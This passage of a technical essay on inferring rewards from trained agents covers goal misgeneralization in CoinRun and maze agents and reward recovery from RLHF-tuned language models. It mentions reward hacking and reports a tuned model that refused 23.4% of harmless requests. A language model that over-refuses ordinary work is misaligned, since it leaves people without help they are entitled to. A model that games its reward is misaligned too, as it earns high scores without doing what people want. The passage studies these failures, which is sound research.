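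They also trained artificial partners to cooperate with a simulated human player. Partners that practised with policies from the distribution scored higher in all three kitchens than those that practised with the ordinary Boltzmann model. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, so better adaptation to each player does not explain the gain.

The reward was known in all of these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, because a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known will not recover the right reward from behaviour, but they leave testing this to future work. Their model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal, which may not hold for a network in states that its training barely covered.

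### Visits that depend on the reward

An agent returns to states and actions that seem valuable and abandons others, so its visit counts depend partly on the reward and are evidence about it. An observer who uses the counts only to set β(s) loses that information.

A common exploration rule for bandits shows how much the counts can reveal. It adds a margin of √(2 ln T/n) to the average reward of an action tried n times, where T is the total number of steps, and picks the action with the highest sum. The agent largely stops trying an inferior action once the margin is about as large as the gap d, so

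n ≈ 2 ln T / d².

Over 10,000 steps, the agent tries an action worse by 1 point about 18 times and one worse by half a point about 74 times. An observer who knows the agent's rule for choosing actions can therefore estimate how bad an action is from how soon the agent stopped trying it. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) develops optimal estimates for bandit learners with low regret and quantifies a trade-off between exploration and reward estimation. This is consistent with the impossibility result for no-regret learners, which covers agents that pick the best action from the start and never explore.

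The dependence also biases the errors. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the agent tries each once, with errors of standard deviation 1. If it then takes only the one that looked better, its estimate of the other stays too low by 0.56 points on average. The derivation of β(s) assumed that errors average zero regardless of the count, but here a low count suggests that the agent underrated an action after an unlucky try.

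A count of visits to a state doesn't show how often the agent tried each action there. Suppose the error in each action's estimated value shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action. If 25 visits are split evenly between two actions and the error in the estimated difference between their values has a standard deviation of 1 point, the network prefers the wrong action 16% of the time when the true difference is 1 point. If 24 of the 25 visits went to one action, the standard deviation is 2.6 points and the network prefers the wrong action 35% of the time. The observer therefore needs a count for each state-action pair, especially since most agents take their favourite action far more often than the others.

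An observer without a training log would have to estimate the visit counts by simulating training under each candidate reward. That takes about as much computation as predicting the network's errors directly.

### Similar states and biased errors

Visit counts and pseudo-counts track skill only if they group similar states as the network does, which was already a problem with KataGo's rings.

A network's shared weights also make its errors in similar states alike, so counting each state once may still count the same error several times. Suppose the network makes the wrong choice in ten similar states, each with the count and gap from the earlier example. If the errors are independent, the ten choices favour the reversed reward by 5.3^10, about 18 million to 1. If all ten come from one error, the ratio is 5.3 to 1. When k errors have correlation ρ with one another, their average varies as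 much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten states and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. The definition of the policy distribution does not solve this problem, because before taking the return into account it treats the action probabilities in different states as independent.

Some function-approximation error may also remain however often the agent visits the state. Suppose this remaining error has standard deviation τ. The coefficient becomes

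β(s) ≈ 1.7 / √(σ²/n(s) + τ²),

which can never exceed 1.7/τ. The table uses σ = 5 and τ = 0.5.

| Training visits | β(s) if all error shrinks | β(s) if some error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 3.4 |

At 10,000 visits, an observer who ignores the remaining error overestimates β tenfold and infers a gap ten times too small.

A consistent bias causes a worse mistake. Suppose overestimation bias raises the worse action's estimate by 2 points relative to the better action's, when the better action is actually worth 1 point more. With σ = 5 and 25 visits, 16% of networks still rank the better action higher. With 400 visits, only about 0.003% do, because practice has reduced the random error that sometimes cancelled the bias. But β(s) in the formula is four times as high at 400 visits, so the observer treats the networks' choices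 as more reliable in states where they are more often wrong.

Someone who controls the training can test the formula by training several networks on a known reward and sorting their choices by visit count and true gap. If the formula is right, the share of wrong choices at a given gap falls towards zero as the visit count rises. If the share levels off above zero, practice does not remove all of the error. If the share rises, the errors are biased, and the observer has to estimate their direction before drawing any conclusion about the reward.

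## An agent that runs past the coin

An observer who discounts a network's behaviour in unfamiliar states may discard the only evidence of which of two goals the network pursues. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

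### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level, and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the player on contact. Collecting the coin earns the only reward, and a level lasts at most 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

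Koch and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The network chose each action from a single image, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin but sometimes ran into it by accident.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. In the tests, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose. The paper shows the rates only in a chart. A commenter on the forum post that announced the results, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that placing the coin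 randomly in 2% of levels cut this failure to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be due to chance, but the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently from the original study, so their rates can't be compared with the original ones.

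### Where the two rewards disagree

Suppose an observer considers two rewards, one that gives a point for the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. In ordinary levels, the coin is at the end, so both rewards predict the same behaviour. Koch and colleagues compare this to experimental unidentifiability, a known problem in reward inference where an observer can distinguish two rewards only in new situations.

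With the weights w(s) introduced for the walking robots, the evidence for "end" over "coin" is

Σ_i w(s_i) [ log π(a_i|s_i; end) − log π(a_i|s_i; coin) ].

In ordinary levels, the bracket is zero. In altered levels, the weight is zero if the observer assumes the agent has no competence there. The sum is then zero however long the observer watches.

An observer who measures the agent's competence by its total reward must first assume what the reward is, so they cannot use that measure to infer the reward. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level is incompetent if the reward is for the coin, but nearly perfect if the reward is for reaching the end.

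An illustrative agent plays 20 altered levels, and in each one it could either collect the coin or run on to the end. It reaches the end in 18 levels and collects the coin in two. An agent choosing at random between two equally likely outcomes would reach the end at least 18 times with probability 211/2^20, or about 0.0002. The result is strong evidence against the erratic behaviour that a β near zero would predict.

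But the program that only moves right would also reach the end regularly if the coins lay off its path, so regular behaviour alone does not show that the agent has a goal. One fixed network may also repeat a single error in all 20 levels, as in the earlier calculation with repeated choices. For example, if the agent recognises a coin only beside the end wall, it would keep running right even if its goal were the coin, because that is where it had always found coins.

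Let q be the probability that a network trained on ordinary levels recognises a coin in a new place. A coin-seeking agent that recognises the coin would almost never produce the 18 runs to the end, but one that doesn't would behave like an agent seeking the end. The runs therefore favour the hypothesis that the agent seeks the end by about 1/(1 − q) to 1. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions about the altered levels.

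| What the observer assumes | Odds in favour of "end" |
|---|---|
| The agent achieves its goal 90% of the time, independently in each level | 2 × 10^15 to 1 |
| The agent achieves its goal 60% of the time, independently in each level | 660 to 1 |
| The agent's behaviour carries no information | 1 to 1 |
| As in the first row, but with a 10% chance that it recognises no moved coins | 10 to 1 |
| As in the first row, but with a 50% chance that it recognises no moved coins | 2 to 1 |

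In the second row, the evidence remains strong despite moderate doubt about the agent's skill. A 60% success rate fits the results poorly, though, because an agent with that rate would have a 0.4% chance of reaching the end in 18 or more levels. In the last two rows, watching thousands more levels of the same kind would not change the odds. To change them, the observer would have to find out whether the network recognises the coin.

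### Wrong goal or failed perception

The agent gets through altered levels competently and consistently heads for one place, which suggests that it learned the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues also tested the agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of levels. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before it. The agent's behaviour fits a goal of moving right, while the critic's values fit a goal of reaching the wall. An observer who inferred the reward from the critic would therefore get a different answer from one who watched the agent, and neither would identify the coin as the reward.

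Some evidence also suggests that the agent fails to perceive the coin. jbkjr and Langosco looked for features inside a CoinRun network that respond to coins. Earlier work on ordinary levels had found one feature that appeared to detect them. In altered levels, several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The two researchers describe these results as somewhat inconclusive. A commenter added that the network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different images, so the test images were less familiar to it than the researchers had assumed.

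If the network became better at recognising coins, an agent that had failed to recognise them should start collecting them, while one that seeks the end of the level should keep running past. It's also possible that neither explanation fits the original network. The coin and the wall always appeared together in training, so training didn't require the network to represent them separately.

A maze-solving network from the same group of researchers gives clearer evidence about perception. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances in each maze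 predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the network would reach the cheese.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The network's most likely action at the point of separation changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations by hand often sent the agent to the corresponding place. The network can therefore detect cheese away from the corner, so its failures probably don't come from a general inability to detect moved cheese.

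Perception still seems to affect its choices. The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted whether the network would go there, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps to reach it. An agent comparing two rewards by travel time should respond only to the number of steps, since it cannot walk through walls. A reward with one term for the cheese and another for the corner would explain much of the behaviour, but the observer would also need to model how strongly the network responds to cheese that looks close.

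Wrong goals and failed perception can also occur together. In another maze, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach pictures of the keys it already held, shown in a corner of the screen. A preference for keys explains why the agent collected too many, but not why it treated the display as part of the maze.

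### Measuring skill by subtask

Obstacles can stop the CoinRun agent from reaching either the coin or the end, so the observer can measure how well the agent avoids them without knowing which reward is correct. Suppose the agent clears 99 of 100 obstacles in ordinary levels and 98 of 100 in altered ones. Lowering β for everything in the altered levels would wrongly predict many more deaths.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe their agents' abilities by subtask, such as collecting apples, collecting shields and dodging monsters in one grid game. They use the term goal misgeneralization only when an agent has the skills needed for the intended goal in a new situation but competently pursues another goal. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used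 a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully through the obstacles but followed the partner and lost points. When they turned the agent's input images upside down, it got stuck. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for CoinRun, where changing the contrast of the images causes a failure of skill.

An observer could build this into the Boltzmann-rational model by giving each subtask its own coefficient:

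π(a|s;R) ∝ exp( β_o Q_o(s,a) + β_g Q_g(s,a;R) ).

Here Q_o is the value of avoiding obstacles, and Q_g is the value of getting closer to the goal under reward R. The split is approximate, since the agent has to survive to reach any goal. The observer can estimate β_o from how the agent handles obstacles and keep that estimate high in altered levels, while staying unsure about β_g.

If the agent's behaviour does not depend on where the coin is, then β_g multiplied by the value of the coin must be close to zero. Either the agent cannot recognise or reach the coin, or the coin is worth nothing to it. As with β(s), skill is confused with stakes, but now only in the choices that involve the coin. The agent's high skill at avoiding obstacles does not show which explanation is right, because it practised avoiding obstacles in every level but never had to find a coin away from the end.

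The agent also never had to turn back for a coin in training, so placing one behind it tests an unpractised movement as well as the agent's goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a test that avoids this problem by placing the coin directly in front of the agent. The agent trained on ordinary levels continues towards the end of the level, while one trained with coins in many places stops heading there. The paper concludes that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour. The test rules out a difficult route as the explanation, but the agent might still fail to recognise the coin.

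Shah and colleagues provisionally count a network as capable of a task if it needs only a little further training to perform well, compared with learning the task from scratch. This definition suggests another test, in which an observer with access to the CoinRun network retrains one copy to collect moved coins and another to collect an unfamiliar object. If the first copy learned much faster, the original network could probably already recognise coins. If both learned at the same speed, its skill with coins was probably no better than its skill with any new object.

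Koch and colleagues tried a more general way to distinguish lack of skill from a wrong goal. They compared how well two kinds of model explained an agent's path through a grid. In the first kind, the agent heads for a particular square. In the second, it follows a fixed rule based on what lies immediately ahead. The first kind had a probability of 0.9999 for a simulated agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that moved at random after its starting point changed. But the experiment did not include an unskilled agent that repeats the same mistake.

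### Preventing the failure, or predicting it

Training can prevent an agent from learning a wrong goal if it includes enough situations where pursuing that goal loses reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose a given amount of the true reward. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

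Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of those levels to be distinguishing levels in two kinds of maze, and 1% in a third. The alternative is to train mostly on levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the competence gap V*(s) − V^π(s) at the start of the level. This method does not require knowing whether the gap comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill, because practice on those levels can correct both.

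When the cheese was away from its usual corner in 1% of levels, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested learned to seek the cheese. Their most flexible method, which also edited levels to create similar ones, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. For this result, the program calculated the best possible return exactly. When it used the agent's own best past result instead, in a maze with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom earned much in the distinguishing levels by chance, so its best past result there was far below what a skilled agent could earn, and the program underestimated its regret.

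Armstrong and colleagues instead used human judgement to choose between the two rewards. Their method produced both candidates from ordinary levels and unrewarded images of altered ones, and a person could then pick the right one by comparing two images. An agent retrained on the chosen reward collected the coin in 71.70% of altered levels. The company that owns the method has not published its details, so other researchers cannot easily check how it works.

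An observer may be able to predict a trained agent's goals in unfamiliar situations from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, and retrained many of them on a second object. They then gave 108 agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 runs for each pair.

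The agents' choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the Boltzmann formula to turn differences in score into probabilities. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. This is good evidence against automatically discarding networks' behavior in unfamiliar situations.

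However, the scores do not distinguish preference from perception. A network that mistook new objects for its training goal might also rank them consistently, according to how closely they resembled that goal. In these mazes, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Koch and colleagues found the opposite in a network trained to reach a yellow gem. That network almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. An observer therefore cannot assume that all networks extend a goal to new objects in the same way.

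Brown and Young also found that features of an agent's first goal still attracted it after it was trained on the second. An observer who knew only the final reward would miss this. They predict the agents' choices by simulating how each stage of training would change a few numbers that represent the agent's preferences. This takes far less computation than training a full network for every candidate reward. It predicts which object the agent will reach, but doesn't show whether the agent recognised the other one.

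## Recovering rewards from fine-tuned language models

Developers also train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust it to write responses that score highly under a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses. Developers often keep the model from before the last stage, and an observer who has both versions can see what that stage changed.

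A fine-tuned language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, the actions are the possible next words or word fragments, and the network gives each one a probability. For a single reply, it is simpler to treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as one action. The probability π(y|x) is then the product of the probabilities of the words or word fragments in y, each given the text before it. Uneven skill means that the model optimizes its reward better on some prompts than on others.

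### The reward as a log-ratio

RLHF usually penalises the model for departing from the starting model, π₀. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

E_π[ r(x,y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the divergence between the new and old distributions of responses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many papers write β for this λ. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

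where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = λ log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into

λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the second term, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relation to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the formula can be rearranged to recover the reward from the optimal policy.

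The term λ log Z(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. It cancels when the observer compares two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in their rewards is λ times the difference in their log-ratios.

The formula for π* has the Boltzmann form, with 1/λ as the rationality coefficient. Its initial odds come from the starting model, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model starts with all actions equally likely. Since λ is the same for every prompt, so is the coefficient. The objective therefore produces equal skill across prompts, but only if training reaches the optimum on every prompt.

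### A prompt that training barely reached

Suppose λ = 0.1 and, on each of two prompts, one response earns 1 point more than another. On a prompt where training has converged, the difference in log-ratios is 10, so training has multiplied the odds of the better response by e^10, or about 22,000. On a prompt that training rarely used, the difference might be only 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. An observer who applies λ = 0.1 to both prompts infers a reward difference of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The observer has mistaken the model's lower skill on the rare prompt for lower stakes, the same error that arises with β(s).

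Training can also miss individual responses to a common prompt. Suppose the starting model writes one response once in a million attempts, and this response earns 1 point more than all the others. The optimal policy would write it about 2% of the time. But if training samples 10,000 responses to the prompt, this response has only a 1% chance of appearing at all. Unless training on similar responses raises its probability, the log-ratio will stay near zero and the observer will conclude that the response is worth no more than the rest.

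### Inferring the reward from samples

An observer who can only sample responses cannot calculate the log-ratio directly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead train a new network to tell the two models' responses apart. For each prompt, they take one response from the tuned model and four from the baseline. The network gives each response a score R, and training raises the probability

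exp(R(x,y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(x,y_j))

for the response that came from the tuned model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i is the tuned one is proportional to π(y_i|x)/π₀(y_i|x). At the optimum, this ratio is exp(r/λ)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels because it is the same for all five responses. The ideal network therefore learns r/λ plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Beigi and colleagues started their main experiments from a version of Llama-2-7B and used five existing reward models as known true rewards. For each one, they compared the recovered reward with the true one, using 50,000 contrastive pairs and a reward network with 98 million parameters. They also retrained the baseline on the recovered reward and used GPT-4 to compare the result with the original tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 rated neither model better overall.

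| True reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Pairs ordered correctly | Retrained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction states a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but the results range from 0.81 to 0.89. In a separate comparison, the retrained model won 48.1% of the time, while a model that only imitated the tuned model's responses won 38.5%. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off.

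These results are good for the prompts as a whole, but they are weak evidence about rare ones. Beigi and colleagues do not state whether the test prompts were new to the reward network, and they report no test on prompts unlike those in its training data. The retraining test could also miss the error in the earlier example. If the observer infers a difference of 0.1 instead of 1 on a rare prompt, full retraining with λ = 0.1 gives a log-ratio difference of 1, so the retrained model matches the original tuned model even though the recovered reward is wrong. Counting correctly ordered pairs would also miss the error, because 0.1 and 1 have the same sign.

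The reward network may partly compensate for uneven training. Because it shares its weights across prompts, it may apply a preference learned from common prompts to a rare one and infer a difference close to 1. But it could also apply the wrong preference. Testing this would require comparing the sizes of the recovered and true differences, with the prompts sorted by how often RLHF used them.

Beigi and colleagues also split the recovered reward into simpler features and looked for those unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what people want. One tuned model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. The features they identified included standard refusal phrases, and further training that penalised these features cut the refusals to 8.2%. This is useful whatever caused the refusals, but it does not show that the original reward model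 favoured refusing harmless requests. A language model that learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, and the recovered reward would look much the same either way.

### Recovering a reward for avoiding toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward from two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) trained with RLHF to avoid toxic text. They fitted a linear score to the original model's internal representation of each text, so that non-toxic outputs from the tuned model scored higher than toxic outputs from the original. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. The choice of examples gave the method some help, because it already separated toxic outputs from non-toxic ones.

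When RLHF went badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified sentences at chance. Its average scores for toxic and non-toxic sentences were both above 400 and differed by only about one point. Joselowitz and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of poor training. An observer who assumed the model was skilled would instead conclude it had no preference about toxicity.

The sizes of the recovered rewards were unreliable even after successful training. For the smaller model, eight recovered rewards classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. When the researchers changed a sentence's structure without changing its meaning, the reward usually kept its sign, but its size varied more than the true reward did as sentences moved away from the training distribution. Both findings suggest that an observer can trust the sign of a recovered reward more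 than its size.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. It uses a Bayesian model with a linear reward and one fixed coefficient, α, for all prompts. On a similar toxicity task, the inferred reward correctly ranked the tuned model's response above the baseline's in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. On a helpfulness task, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models.

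The inferred reward's variance rose steeply with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Bou and colleagues conclude that the variance reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. Much of this correlation follows from their model, however. If φ_j(y) are the features of a response and σ_j is the uncertainty in each reward weight, the variance is

Σ_j σ_j² φ_j(y)².

The features were rescaled to average zero in the training data, so a response far from that average has a high variance almost automatically. But in a separate test, the variance detected responses to prompts containing irrelevant keywords much better than a toxicity classifier did.

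High variance means that the observer has too little data on a topic, not necessarily that the language model lacks skill there. The observer may have seen few prompts about cooking even though RLHF used thousands of them. It could also collect a lot of data on a topic that RLHF barely covered, and the inferred distribution would then narrow around the model's weak preferences on that topic. More data makes the observer more confident in both cases, but brings it closer to the training reward only in the first.

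*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers a reward from expert demonstrations by training a small classifier to separate them from a model's own responses, then uses this reward to improve the model. The reward describes what the experts do, so the model's skill matters less.

### Log-ratios on unfamiliar prompts

The clearest test of log-ratios on unfamiliar prompts comes from models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The original DPO paper did not settle how well such models generalise to unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's log-ratio with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. It used three models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each method identified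 the response that people or GPT-4 preferred.

On data like the training set, the log-ratio and the ordinary reward model did about equally well, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the reward model was ahead in more than 90%, and the log-ratio's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%. In one controlled test, Lin and colleagues trained both on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, where the log-ratio again did worse.

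Anyone who infers a reward from a tuned model's log-ratios should therefore expect more mistakes on unfamiliar prompts, though the average drop in accuracy in these tests was modest. Accuracy measures only whether the log-ratio favours the right response, so it would not reveal a preference that is ten times too weak. The results may not apply exactly to RLHF, which usually trains the model on its own responses, while DPO learns from a fixed set.

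### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Part of a language model's uneven skill comes from before fine-tuning. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where this should not matter. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence but 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

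Training for reasoning reduces this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. On the cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely.

They also compared common tasks with rare versions of the same tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Earlier models did much worse on some of the rare versions, but o1 did about equally well on both. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the same letter, o1 did worse at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more text to reason about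 the rare version. The length of a model's reasoning could help an observer identify unfamiliar tasks even when accuracy does not.

Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 show a much larger gap between common and rare programming languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 problems to solve in seven languages. Five of the languages are esoteric, meaning they were designed to be strange. The table gives the best result for each language across all models and prompting methods, along with the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with that language.

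| Language | Repositories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models had each language's documentation, and the best result came when they could also run their programs and correct them up to five times. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

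Rarity cannot explain the whole gap, because programs in these languages are also harder to write, and difficulty is a separate cause of error, as with the board-game programs. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98, yet the models did worse in it. McCoy and colleagues isolated rarity better by comparing two versions of the same task, but they tested an older model. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap that Sharma and Chopra found.

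Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass their tests in any language. An observer who assumes the model is equally skilled in every language would infer from its failures in esoteric languages that the developers gave little reward for working programs in those languages.

Comparing the tuned model with its starting model can prevent some of these mistakes. Suppose that, for a coded message, the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a common but wrong sentence as the correct, unusual one. The correct sentence earns 1 point more, and λ = 0.1. Full training would multiply the odds of the correct sentence by 22,000, making it 22 times as likely as the wrong one. If training gets only halfway, with a log-ratio difference of 5, it multiplies the odds by 148, and the model still produces the wrong sentence in 87% of choices between the two.

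An observer who looks only at these choices infers that the wrong sentence earns more reward. An observer who calculates the log-ratio infers that the correct one earns 0.5 points more, which is half the true difference. The starting model provides information that was missing for the Atari agents and walking robots. Comparing the fine-tuned model with it removes errors that were present before fine-tuning, but not errors that fine-tuning introduced.

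### A coefficient for each prompt

None of the reward-recovery methods described here models the language model's skill by prompt. Beigi and colleagues assume one λ for all prompts, Bou and colleagues one α, and Joselowitz and colleagues have no term for skill. A simple extension would give each prompt a number c(x) for how far training progressed there:

difference in log-ratios = c(x) × difference in rewards / λ.

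On the rare prompt in the first example, c(x) is 0.1. An observer who knew this could divide the inferred difference of 0.1 by 0.1 and recover the true difference of 1.

A developer cannot separate c(x) from the reward using only the tuned model's responses, but could estimate it by fine-tuning the same starting model on a known reward, with the same prompts and settings, and comparing the log-ratios with the true reward differences. The experiments with five known reward models already include most of what this would require. The developer could apply the estimates to a model whose reward is unknown if c(x) depended mainly on how often training used prompts like x, but not if it changed from one reward to another.

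A small c(x) magnifies other errors, as a low β does. On the rare prompt, an error of 1 in the log-ratio difference changes the corrected reward difference by one point, which is enough to hide the preference.
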